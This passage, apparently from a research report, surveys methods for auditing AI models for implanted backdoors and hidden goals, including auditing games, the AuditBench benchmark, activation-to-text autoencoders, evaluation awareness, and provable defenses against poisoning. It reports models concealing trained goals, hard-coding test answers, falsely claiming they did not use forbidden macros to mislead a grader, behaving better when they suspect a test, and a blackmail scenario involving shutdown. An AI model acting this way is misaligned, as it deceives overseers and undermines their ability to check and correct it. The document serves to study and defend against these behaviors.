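Comparing a model with a reference version doesn't reduce the chance that the reference itself contains an implant. Suppose the bank estimates a 0.5% chance that it does, and a 1% chance that the vendor added an implant later. If a comparison that detects 90% of added implants, with a 5% false positive rate, finds nothing, the second figure falls to about 0.11%. The total chance of an implant is still about 0.6%, and even a perfect comparison would leave it at 0.5%.

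### What identical weights prove

If a model and its trusted earlier version have identical weights and run on the same software, they give every next token the same probability for every input, including triggers that nobody has thought of. The same software here means the same program for splitting text into tokens, the same hidden instructions added to the prompt, and the same rounding of numbers. An auditor can check in minutes whether the weights match by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the files. If the weights and software both match, that proves the models behave identically, without any interpretation or test prompts, though the earlier version could itself have an implanted behavior.

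A partial match with the trusted version also narrows the search for an implant. If the token vectors and the first 28 of 32 layers are unchanged, the activations up to that point are the same for every input, so anything the vendor added must work through the last four layers. Those layers could still hold an implant, since Hase and colleagues successfully edited facts at nearly every layer they tried.

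A small difference does not guarantee a small effect. For a matrix that multiplies an activation vector a, the change in the result obeys

‖ΔW a‖ ≤ σ₁‖a‖

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of ΔW. This limits the effect within one layer, but later layers can magnify it. If each of 30 later layers could double a disturbance, the limit on the final effect would be about a billion times larger and would exclude almost nothing. In the other direction, two models can have very different weights and compute exactly the same function, so a large difference doesn't prove that the behavior changed.

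The bank can't use the proof for the loan model itself, because it is paying the vendor to change the weights. It can verify which matrices changed and have an auditor interpret the changes. The auditor has to measure the power of that interpretation for the certificate, using implants that make up a small part of broad fine-tuning like the vendor's.

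## Auditing for hidden goals that have no trigger

A hidden goal with no trigger affects many ordinary conversations, so an auditor does not have to guess a secret phrase, and trigger search is of little use. But a travel assistant that favors one airline group may do so only slightly in any given reply.

The auditor also has to work out why a model behaves as it does. Suppose the assistant recommends the same airline in 60% of its answers about fares. The airline may be cheaper, the training data may have mentioned it more often, or the assistant may have a goal of promoting it. These explanations imply different answers on other subjects, such as airport safety. However, the auditor can test an explanation only after thinking of it, and may not have been told what kind of goal to look for.

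A model can also develop a hidden goal that nobody implanted. Developers train models with automatic graders, and a model may learn to pursue high grades instead of the good work the grades are meant to measure. Auditors then have no vendor to question or implanting method to study. They also learn less from comparing the model with an earlier version, because the change may have come from the same broad training that made the model useful.

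### An auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether researchers could find a hidden goal without knowing what it was. The test used the version of Claude described earlier, whose hidden goal was to produce responses that reward models would score highly. Anthropic had trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

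The other five served as a check. The model exploited them too, although it had not been rewarded for doing so, along with new errors that the researchers introduced during testing. The 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that the model believed reward models liked them. This is good evidence that it had learned a goal and not just 47 separate habits. The model readily admitted the goal at first, so Anthropic trained it not to.

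Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the weights and a representative sample of the training data. The fourth had neither and could only prompt the model. After a period of open investigation, the organizers told each team about one of the 52 behaviors and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams with training data all gave the correct answer. They chatted with the model, wrote the first words of its replies and examined its internals with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic reports that the decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the errors. A team that found them could read the whole list of errors in the documents, or ask the model what it knew about errors in reward models. The team without the data failed to identify the cause.

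The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active, one of which led to the documents. Anthropic later found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. The success is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that sparse autoencoders can extract a secret from a model.

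The autoencoder did better than searching the data when the starting point was an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. The search for similar text returned only more recipes, but some of the autoencoder features active during the recipe were about errors in reward models. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

The game's results are encouraging for developers, who have their own training data. A buyer usually lacks that data, which puts it in much the same position as the team that failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance because there were only four. It also warns that in a real case, no small set of documents may explain the problem.

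### AuditBench

A human team can audit a given model only once, because afterwards it knows what was hidden. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead, which can start fresh each time, so researchers can compare auditing tools across many models. Some of its 14 implanted behaviors depend on context, but most have no fixed trigger phrase.

For each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They taught the behavior through either documents or demonstrations in conversation, and varied how strongly they trained the model not to confess. They reported in their announcement that, before any training against confession, models trained on documents admitted the behavior on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on demonstrations did so on about 9%. The stronger training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

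The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and in most configurations had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool. The table gives results for some of the tools.

| Tool in addition to plain chat | Hidden behavior identified |
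|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing replies begun by the auditor, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. One has the model continue a passage that isn't formatted as a chat. Another has it write what a user might say, which can reveal the kinds of conversation it trained on. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, which plain chat rarely revealed. When the model wrote the user's side, it wrote messages from users who claimed to be Anthropic researchers. The agent then tested how the model treated such users, and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

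White-box tools helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, with the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools than with plain chat.

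Some tools helped much more on particular models than they did on average. One document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with plain chat. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). But it did even better with a black-box tool, succeeding in 15.

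Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without improving the investigation. Agents often didn't use their tools. In two-thirds of runs where the raw-text tool came without generated prompts, agents never called it. Other tools produced false leads. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents spent time investigating these false confessions.

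The agents sometimes had good evidence but missed the right explanation. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its active features included one about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. A more capable agent might have made the connection. A low score may therefore reflect the investigator as well as the tool, and testing the tool alone can overstate how much it will help in an audit.

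These success rates don't measure the statistical power that a certificate needs. The agent knew that every model had a planted behavior, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. A real auditor has to decide whether a model has a planted behavior at all. The benchmark's main experiment included no clean models, so it couldn't measure how often the agent would report a goal that wasn't there.

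The agent also did much worse than its average on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession. Across the tools, it identified 22.2% of their behaviors, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor cannot rely on the 58% figure without knowing which group a model with a real hidden goal would resemble.

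### Turning activations into text

A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a list of features to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a method that produces readable text instead.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under audit. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the vector. Training adjusts both models to minimize the average of

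‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. An FVE of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 means that it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

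If the reconstructor can recover a vector from a description, the description must contain a lot of information about the vector. But the training does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

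The verbalizer's false statements are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, it might name a source that the text never mentions. Its descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading the text, but can't check claims about the model's intentions that way, so the researchers look for confirmation from other methods.

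Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian well before anything in the message suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they searched the data and found such examples.

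In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. In both cases the auditors had already seen the odd behavior, so the method helped them explain it, which is easier than finding a problem that nobody has noticed.

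Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to testing discovery when they gave an AI agent the model from the 2025 auditing game. Without access to the model's training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the hidden goal in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents with other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3% of runs. The autoencoder's own training used only general text, so that training could not have taught it the answer. However, it started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents.

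This is progress on the task the fourth team failed, but it is far from enough to certify a model. If a buyer puts the chance of a hidden goal at 20%, a clean result from an audit with 15% power lowers it only to 17.5%, even if the audit never raises a false alarm. If runs were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed about 96% of the time, but the auditor would have to determine which of the 20 reports to believe when most of them were wrong.

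The experiment also depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers applied the autoencoder just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature about errors in reward models. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often revealed particular errors, but not the idea that connected them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, and each autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train.

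Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information in a model may be impossible to put into words. They give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model cannot describe, although other methods can detect it.

### Models that suspect a test

Relying on behavioral evidence means assuming that a model acts the same way in an audit as in use. This assumption has become harder to defend because recent models often recognize when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

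The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

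A model with no hidden goal may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual. But a model with a hidden goal might always conceal it when it suspects a test. If such a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, and an auditor sees no misbehavior in 10,000 tests, only about 400 of those tests are informative. With 95% confidence, the rate of misbehavior in runs where the model suspects nothing could then be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 tests were informative. This bound applies to real use only if the 400 tests resemble it, and they may instead be the easiest or strangest tests.

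There is some direct evidence that awareness changes behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task where Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the share only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

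Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internals for awareness of being tested. The reviewers judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts, the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little about whether this made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how much to discount the audit's results.

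White-box tools have an advantage here, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. In an Anthropic test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In one run, it declined without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Opus 4.6 counted as aware on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. The measure generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic. It also fell when they steered the activations away from awareness and rose when they steered toward it. These results support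 using the measure to compare tests, but the researchers caution that 26% is not an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail test, the measure missed some suspicions that the model had written down.

An auditor can use such a measure to find the less realistic tests and improve them. The auditor can also repeat a test while steering the model away from awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did in its audit of Opus 4.6. If the model behaves worse under steering, its good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test. But steering can disturb a model in other ways, so the auditor needs to compare the result with the effect of steering in unrelated directions.

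### Goals that nobody planted

Nearly all the measured success rates come from goals that researchers planted. These rates apply to goals that arise by accident only if the two kinds leave similar evidence.

Planted goals are probably easier to find, in some ways, than goals that develop gradually during training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models were narrowly fine-tuned, which leaves unusually clear traces. The model in Anthropic's game was trained on documents that stated its goal, which may have helped both the winning teams and the autoencoder. A goal that developed gradually might not be stated in any document, and the model might have no concept that names it.

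In another way, planted goals are harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers train the models to conceal them. An AuditBench model that was trained on documents but not trained to conceal its behavior revealed it half of the time. An accidental goal might be just as easy to discover by asking. But if graders penalize honest admissions, a model whose goal is to get high grades may learn to hide that goal without anyone intending it to.

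Anthropic's audits have found unplanned behavior of roughly this kind. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was given a task and told not to use macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used one anyway and added a line to its work saying that it had not. Descriptions of its activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not written that this was its aim. The behavior resembles the goal that Anthropic planted in 2025, which makes the planted goal look more realistic. But a single transcript does not establish that the model had a lasting goal.

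In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent audited five models with Anthropic's production methods. They correctly identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag the two harmless ones. With so few models, the audit's detection rate could still be as low as 37% and its false positive rate as high as 78%, each at 95% confidence. Researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so even a larger test of this kind would give little evidence about whether the audit can find a goal that a model hides.

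An implanter who knows how the audit works can choose the goal that the audit is least likely to detect, so only the lowest detection rate matters. Accidental goals from ordinary training are not chosen to evade the audit, so the average detection rate might be enough. But that average would have to cover the goals that training actually produces, and researchers have no representative sample of those.

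Developers can also bring back the problem of the lowest power by accident if they retrain until a model passes. Suppose training produces two kinds of hidden goal equally often, and an audit always catches the first and never the second, so its average power is 50%. If the developer retrains after every failure, any hidden goal in the model that finally passes is of the second kind. The audit still reduces the number of models with hidden goals, but it cannot detect the ones that remain. Changing the training to fix the cause of a failure is less risky than trying again, although it too can favor goals that the audit does not detect.

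Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely in its models. In addition to the results of the alignment assessment, it cites experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the particular training that these models received. Each of these four reasons alone supports at most "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion requires them to be at least partly independent. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

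### What interpretability might achieve

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared this to a medical scan, which can show a disease before symptoms appear. Developers could scan a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, change its training, and scan it again.

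If a model can behave well because it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind will not settle whether it is safe, but an independent scan of its internals might. Amodei also points to rapid progress in interpretability. Within a few years, researchers had gone from studying single neurons to finding millions of features in a commercial model and tracing some of its reasoning steps. Some of the winning teams in the auditing game had made good use of these tools. Amodei's main worry is that very powerful AI might arrive before the scan is ready.

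Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagreed about ten days later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He argues that current methods leave too much of a model unexplained, so a deceptive plan could depend on whatever a sparse autoencoder leaves out. Finding signs of deception can be strong evidence of it, but failing to find them is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda does not think black-box methods can provide high reliability either, because a capable model might recognize the tests. He therefore thinks interpretability should be one layer of defense among several, useful for explaining strange behavior and for checking whether a model knows it is being tested.

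These positions are partly compatible. A tool could detect most problems that occur in practice and still miss a deliberately concealed goal. Nanda's objection matters more for certifying absence, because a certificate depends on what a clean result means.

Results since then support parts of both arguments. On AuditBench, simple black-box tools beat every white-box tool overall, and access to model internals did not help on average against the models trained hardest not to confess. But natural language autoencoders revealed a hidden goal without access to the training data, which other tools almost never did, and they also revealed suspicions that models had not expressed. Amodei's deadline has not passed, but a success rate of 12% to 15% on one planted goal is far from reliable detection.

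Using several methods helps only if they miss different goals. If two audits each miss 20% of hidden goals, together they might miss anywhere from none to 20%. AuditBench provides some evidence that methods can complement each other. One tool gave the agent summaries of long conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, and lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%. Yet with these summaries the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the summaries reduced its successes from 60 to 37. An auditor who ran both would cover more behaviors than either method alone, but would still need to know how often both miss the same goal.

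## Guarantees that do not require finding the implant

Every audit so far has depended on finding something, such as a trigger, an altered weight or a suspicious reply, so a clean result is only as reliable as the search. A guarantee that held whether or not anyone could find the implant would avoid this weakness. Researchers have looked for one in proofs about a model's outputs, software that limits which text can affect those outputs, controls on training, and methods that replace the model's answers.

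### Proofs about a model's outputs

If a model has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how it behaves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied whether understanding a model's internals could shorten such a proof.

They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward block, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Each proof guarantees that

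average score over all inputs ≥ b

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One part of the proof is a calculation that gets b from the model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that b can't exceed the true average, whatever the weights are. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The weights show that attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so the largest number usually dominates, and that the head copies the number it attends to. If a model of this design is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them, so a proof only has to check the simpler ones. Even shorter proofs approximate parts of the model and assume the worst about whatever the approximation leaves out.

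| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate one component, with a crude error bound | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further reduces that guarantee much more. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful description of the model gave better bounds. The main obstacle was the small errors that remained. When the researchers approximated several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound became useless, although the actual combined error was small.

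The second proof is valuable to an auditor because it shows that the model answers correctly on each sequence it covers, so no implant can change those answers. But it doesn't cover 4.7% of sequences, or nearly 790,000, and one is enough for a backdoor. The method also requires an exact definition of a right answer. That is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for flattery or a hidden loyalty.

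Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one kind of model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which would work for any model that has one. The proof replaces each layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and keeps track of the error:

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify an incoming error, and tₗ is the error the layer adds. If each of four layers adds 0.01 and can magnify an incoming error tenfold, the limit after the fourth layer is about 11. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the researchers got a meaningful limit for single feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

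Other recent work certifies the tools that auditors use to read a model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff calculate a limit δ such that

‖h − D(z)‖∞ ≤ δ

for every activation vector h in a region around those that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. This means that no entry of the sparse autoencoder's rebuilt vector D(z) is off by more than δ. On the small version of GPT-2, the errors grew in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer reduced the certified limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the sentence. Part of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word.

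Such a certificate shows how far an auditor can trust the autoencoder's description of one layer, not whether the model has an implant. Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately because current verification programs can't handle the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) chains its certificates, but through at most four layers of a synthetic transformer.

### Guaranteed detection of small triggers

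Another approach guarantees detection only for backdoors that meet a stated condition. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced the first such detector, for image classifiers.

The detector takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records how often the classifier chooses each class. It averages these frequencies over the images and uses the largest average as its test statistic. A clean classifier with ten classes still assigns most slightly noisy images to their own class, so every class averages about 10%. If a backdoor's trigger is a small change to the image, some noisy images end up close to triggered ones, which raises the average for the implanter's target class. To set a threshold, the auditor trains up to 100 clean models on a small data set and flags the classifier if its statistic is higher than nearly all of theirs.

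Xiang and colleagues prove that the detector will flag a backdoored classifier whenever

Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

where Δ is the farthest the trigger moves any of the sampled images, σ is the amount of noise and s is the threshold. The trigger's robustness, π, is the lowest probability that a triggered image still gets the target class after the noise. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, s = 0.6 and π = 0.95, the guarantee covers triggers with a Δ of up to 1.39. If π is only 0.7, it covers triggers up to 0.27. A backdoor is therefore easiest to certify against when its trigger is small and reliable.

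The auditor can't check the condition without knowing the trigger, but doesn't need to. If the detector flags nothing, any backdoor in the classifier must violate the inequality. This rules out a precisely defined set of backdoors, even if the implanter controlled the whole training process. The researchers also bound the false positive rate, assuming that the auditor's small models tend to have higher statistics than properly trained clean models.

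For each of four image collections, the researchers trained 50 classifiers with random triggers of size 0.75 or less, and 50 clean ones. At the best settings, the results were as follows:

| Images | Detection guaranteed | Backdoors detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
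| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 40% | 72% | 10% |

The guarantee weakens when triggers are more conspicuous. With a visible square as the trigger on traffic signs, the detector found 90% of the backdoors, but the theorem guaranteed detection of only 15%. The guarantee doesn't cover backdoors with several triggers or targets, and the researchers say the method can neither detect nor certify one existing type of subtle trigger.

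The largest network in these tests was ResNet-34, an image classifier with about 21 million parameters. The theorem can't be applied directly to the bank's loan model, because it measures a trigger by how much it changes an image's pixel values. Adding "blue heron at noon" to an application inserts several new tokens, which isn't a small change in any obvious sense.

### Keeping text out of the computation

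A bank that can't tell whether a model responds to a secret phrase could still prevent the phrase from affecting the decision. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft describes a way to do this in software and proves a form of noninterference. Noninterference is a computer security term for a guarantee that one piece of information cannot affect a given part of a system.

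The guarantee applies to a marked stretch of text, called a span, with a fixed position and length. It has two conditions:

1. In every layer, no information passes from the span to positions outside it.
2. The software is deterministic, so that the same computation always gives exactly the same result, whatever else the computer is processing at the time.

Under these conditions, replacing the span with any other text of the same length leaves every activation outside it bit-for-bit identical. The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vectors outside the span depend only on the tokens outside it. If the activations outside the span are unchanged after one layer, they are also unchanged after the next, because that layer computes them without using anything from inside the span.

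In an ordinary transformer, only the attention blocks move information between positions, so it is enough to stop outside positions from attending to the span. Some newer designs also carry a running summary from one position to the next. For these, the software recomputes the summary as if the span were absent.

Russinovich ran four tests on each of ten models with 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters:

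- Replacing the span's content left every outside activation identical.
- Attention from outside positions to the span was exactly zero.
- Documents without a marked span gave the same activations as before.
- The normal model answered eight out of eight questions about facts that appeared only inside a span, and the restricted model answered none.

All ten models passed. For exact equality, the largest needed a setting that made the software run all of its internal subnetworks. It normally sends each token through only a few of them.

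No other guarantee here has been achieved for language models this large. The proof also does not depend on the values of the weights, so it holds for a model that contains an implant. If the bank marked the box where applicants write comments, a trigger phrase there would have no effect on the decision. The bank's own software would have to place the markers, and the bank would have to run the model itself or trust whoever does.

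The model can't use the marked text at all, so the method doesn't help if the bank wants the model to consider an applicant's explanation for a missed payment. The method also leaves the implant in place, so a trigger in an unmarked field, such as a particular income, would still work. Even the length of a comment could be a trigger unless the software pads all comments to the same length, as Russinovich recommends for applications that must hide the length. For a loan decision, the bank could get similar protection by leaving the comments out of the prompt. Marking a span is more useful when the text has to stay in a document that people also read.

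### Voting over separately trained models

Some guarantees come from how a developer trains a model. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into k separate parts and train one classifier on each. An example's content alone determines its part, so adding a poisoned example can't move other examples to different parts. All k classifiers then vote on how to classify each new input.

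Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. The answer is then certain to stay the same if someone adds or removes at most

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

examples, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the bank's vendor trains 100 loan models this way, and 70 vote to reject an application while 30 vote to approve it. If ties count as rejections, ρ = (70 − 30)/2 = 20. Twenty poisoned examples could change at most 20 votes, which would produce a 50–50 tie and still reject the application. Twenty-one might be enough to get the loan approved. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, and can affect two parts. The rejection is therefore guaranteed against at most ten altered examples.

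The bank can calculate this margin for any application, including one with a trigger, without knowing that a trigger exists. The theorem also applies when the models have already learned from poisoned data. If their vote has a margin of 20, models trained without up to 20 poisoned additions would have reached the same decision. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

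Levine and Feizi found that, for at least half of the test images, the vote provably tolerated over 500 poisoned images on handwritten digits, 20 on traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. If the implanter could change only labels, a modified method tolerated over 600 changes on digits, 176 on traffic signs and over 300 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the data into more parts allows more votes but leaves each classifier fewer examples to learn from, and on harder tasks the classifiers soon make too many mistakes. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense if the conjecture in the title is true and the classifiers use the most data-efficient learning method.

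This would be demanding at scale. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to implant a behavior in a language model. A vote that tolerates 250 added documents needs a margin of 500, so even if it were always unanimous, it would take at least 500 language models, each trained on about a 500th of the data.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to text by having models vote on each token. The researchers compared a single version of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, with a group of 20 trained on separate parts of a human-preference data set. They had manipulated 10% of the data to promote a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. The attack succeeded in 9% to 47% of cases against the single model and in 0% to 3% against the group. These rates were measured rather than guaranteed, and by Levine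 and Feizi's formula, the guarantee for a vote among 20 models covers at most ten added examples.

The guarantee from voting covers only the data that the developer divides among the models. If all 100 loan models start from the same downloaded language model and that model has an implant, they may all vote for the same wrong answer.

### Verifying a training run

Partition voting does not protect against someone who edits the weights after training. To rule that out, the bank could ask for proof that running the vendor's declared program on the declared data produced exactly these weights.

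The bank could repeat the training itself, but that would cost as much as the original run. In their work on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that would let a vendor prove it had done the computation correctly. The bank could check the proof quickly, and a dishonest vendor would almost certainly fail the check, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training.

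In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check for neural networks that needs less computation. The developer gives the verifier the training data, the code and the weights saved at different stages of training. The verifier then reruns selected parts of the training and checks that each leads from one set of saved weights to the next.

Checking only some stretches works well against extensive tampering but poorly against a single change. Suppose a run has 10,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 100 chosen at random. The check has a 95% chance of including at least one altered stretch if someone tampered with 300 of them, but only a 1% chance if someone tampered with one. A knowledge edit changes one matrix once, so a careful verifier would also look for stretches where the weights changed unusually. Repeated runs may also differ slightly because of rounding on different hardware,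 and any tolerance the verifier allows for these differences could conceal a small edit.

The verifier also has to check the random numbers. Training uses them to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and software usually generates them all from one starting number, the seed. In the white-box theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, the implanter tampers only with the random numbers, so a verifier who checked only the data and the algorithm would approve a model with an undetectable backdoor.

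Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the vendor can prove that it drew them properly, or several independent servers can generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Choi and colleagues also describe how a developer can commit to a seed in advance.

These guarantees work best when the vendor supplies only computing power. If the vendor also chooses the data and the training method, as most do, verification shows only that it trained the model the way it said it did. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it open. The bank would have to judge the vendor's choices itself, starting with the data.

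### Why inspecting the data is not enough

Certified methods can find poisoned examples, but only in limited settings. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a preliminary image classifier on the suspect data, add random noise to each image and measure how much the classifier's probabilities change. Triggers tend to be robust to noise, so the probabilities change less for poisoned images than for clean ones. They derive a bound on false alarms and a condition under which detection is certain. The guarantee requires clean images for comparison and a preliminary classifier that has learned the backdoor.

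The same study shows that methods without a guarantee can fail badly on unfamiliar data. On handwritten digits, three existing detectors found between 62% and 99% of poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but all three found almost none when it was 200 times the size.

These methods look for examples that contain a trigger, but harmful training data may not contain one. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference, such as a liking for cats, had it write number sequences, and removed any that might refer to the preference. A second model trained only on the remaining sequences picked up the preference anyway, an effect they named subliminal learning. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, which suggests that the numbers carry traces of the first model's weights rather than a hidden message that a reader could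 decode.

An inspector could read every example in such a data set and find nothing wrong. To rule this out, the bank would need to know which model generated the data and whether anyone had tampered with that model. Since developers now use a lot of text written by other models, the records might have to go back through several generations of models. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes reducing the effect by training on the outputs of several models, but a developer would first have to suspect the problem.

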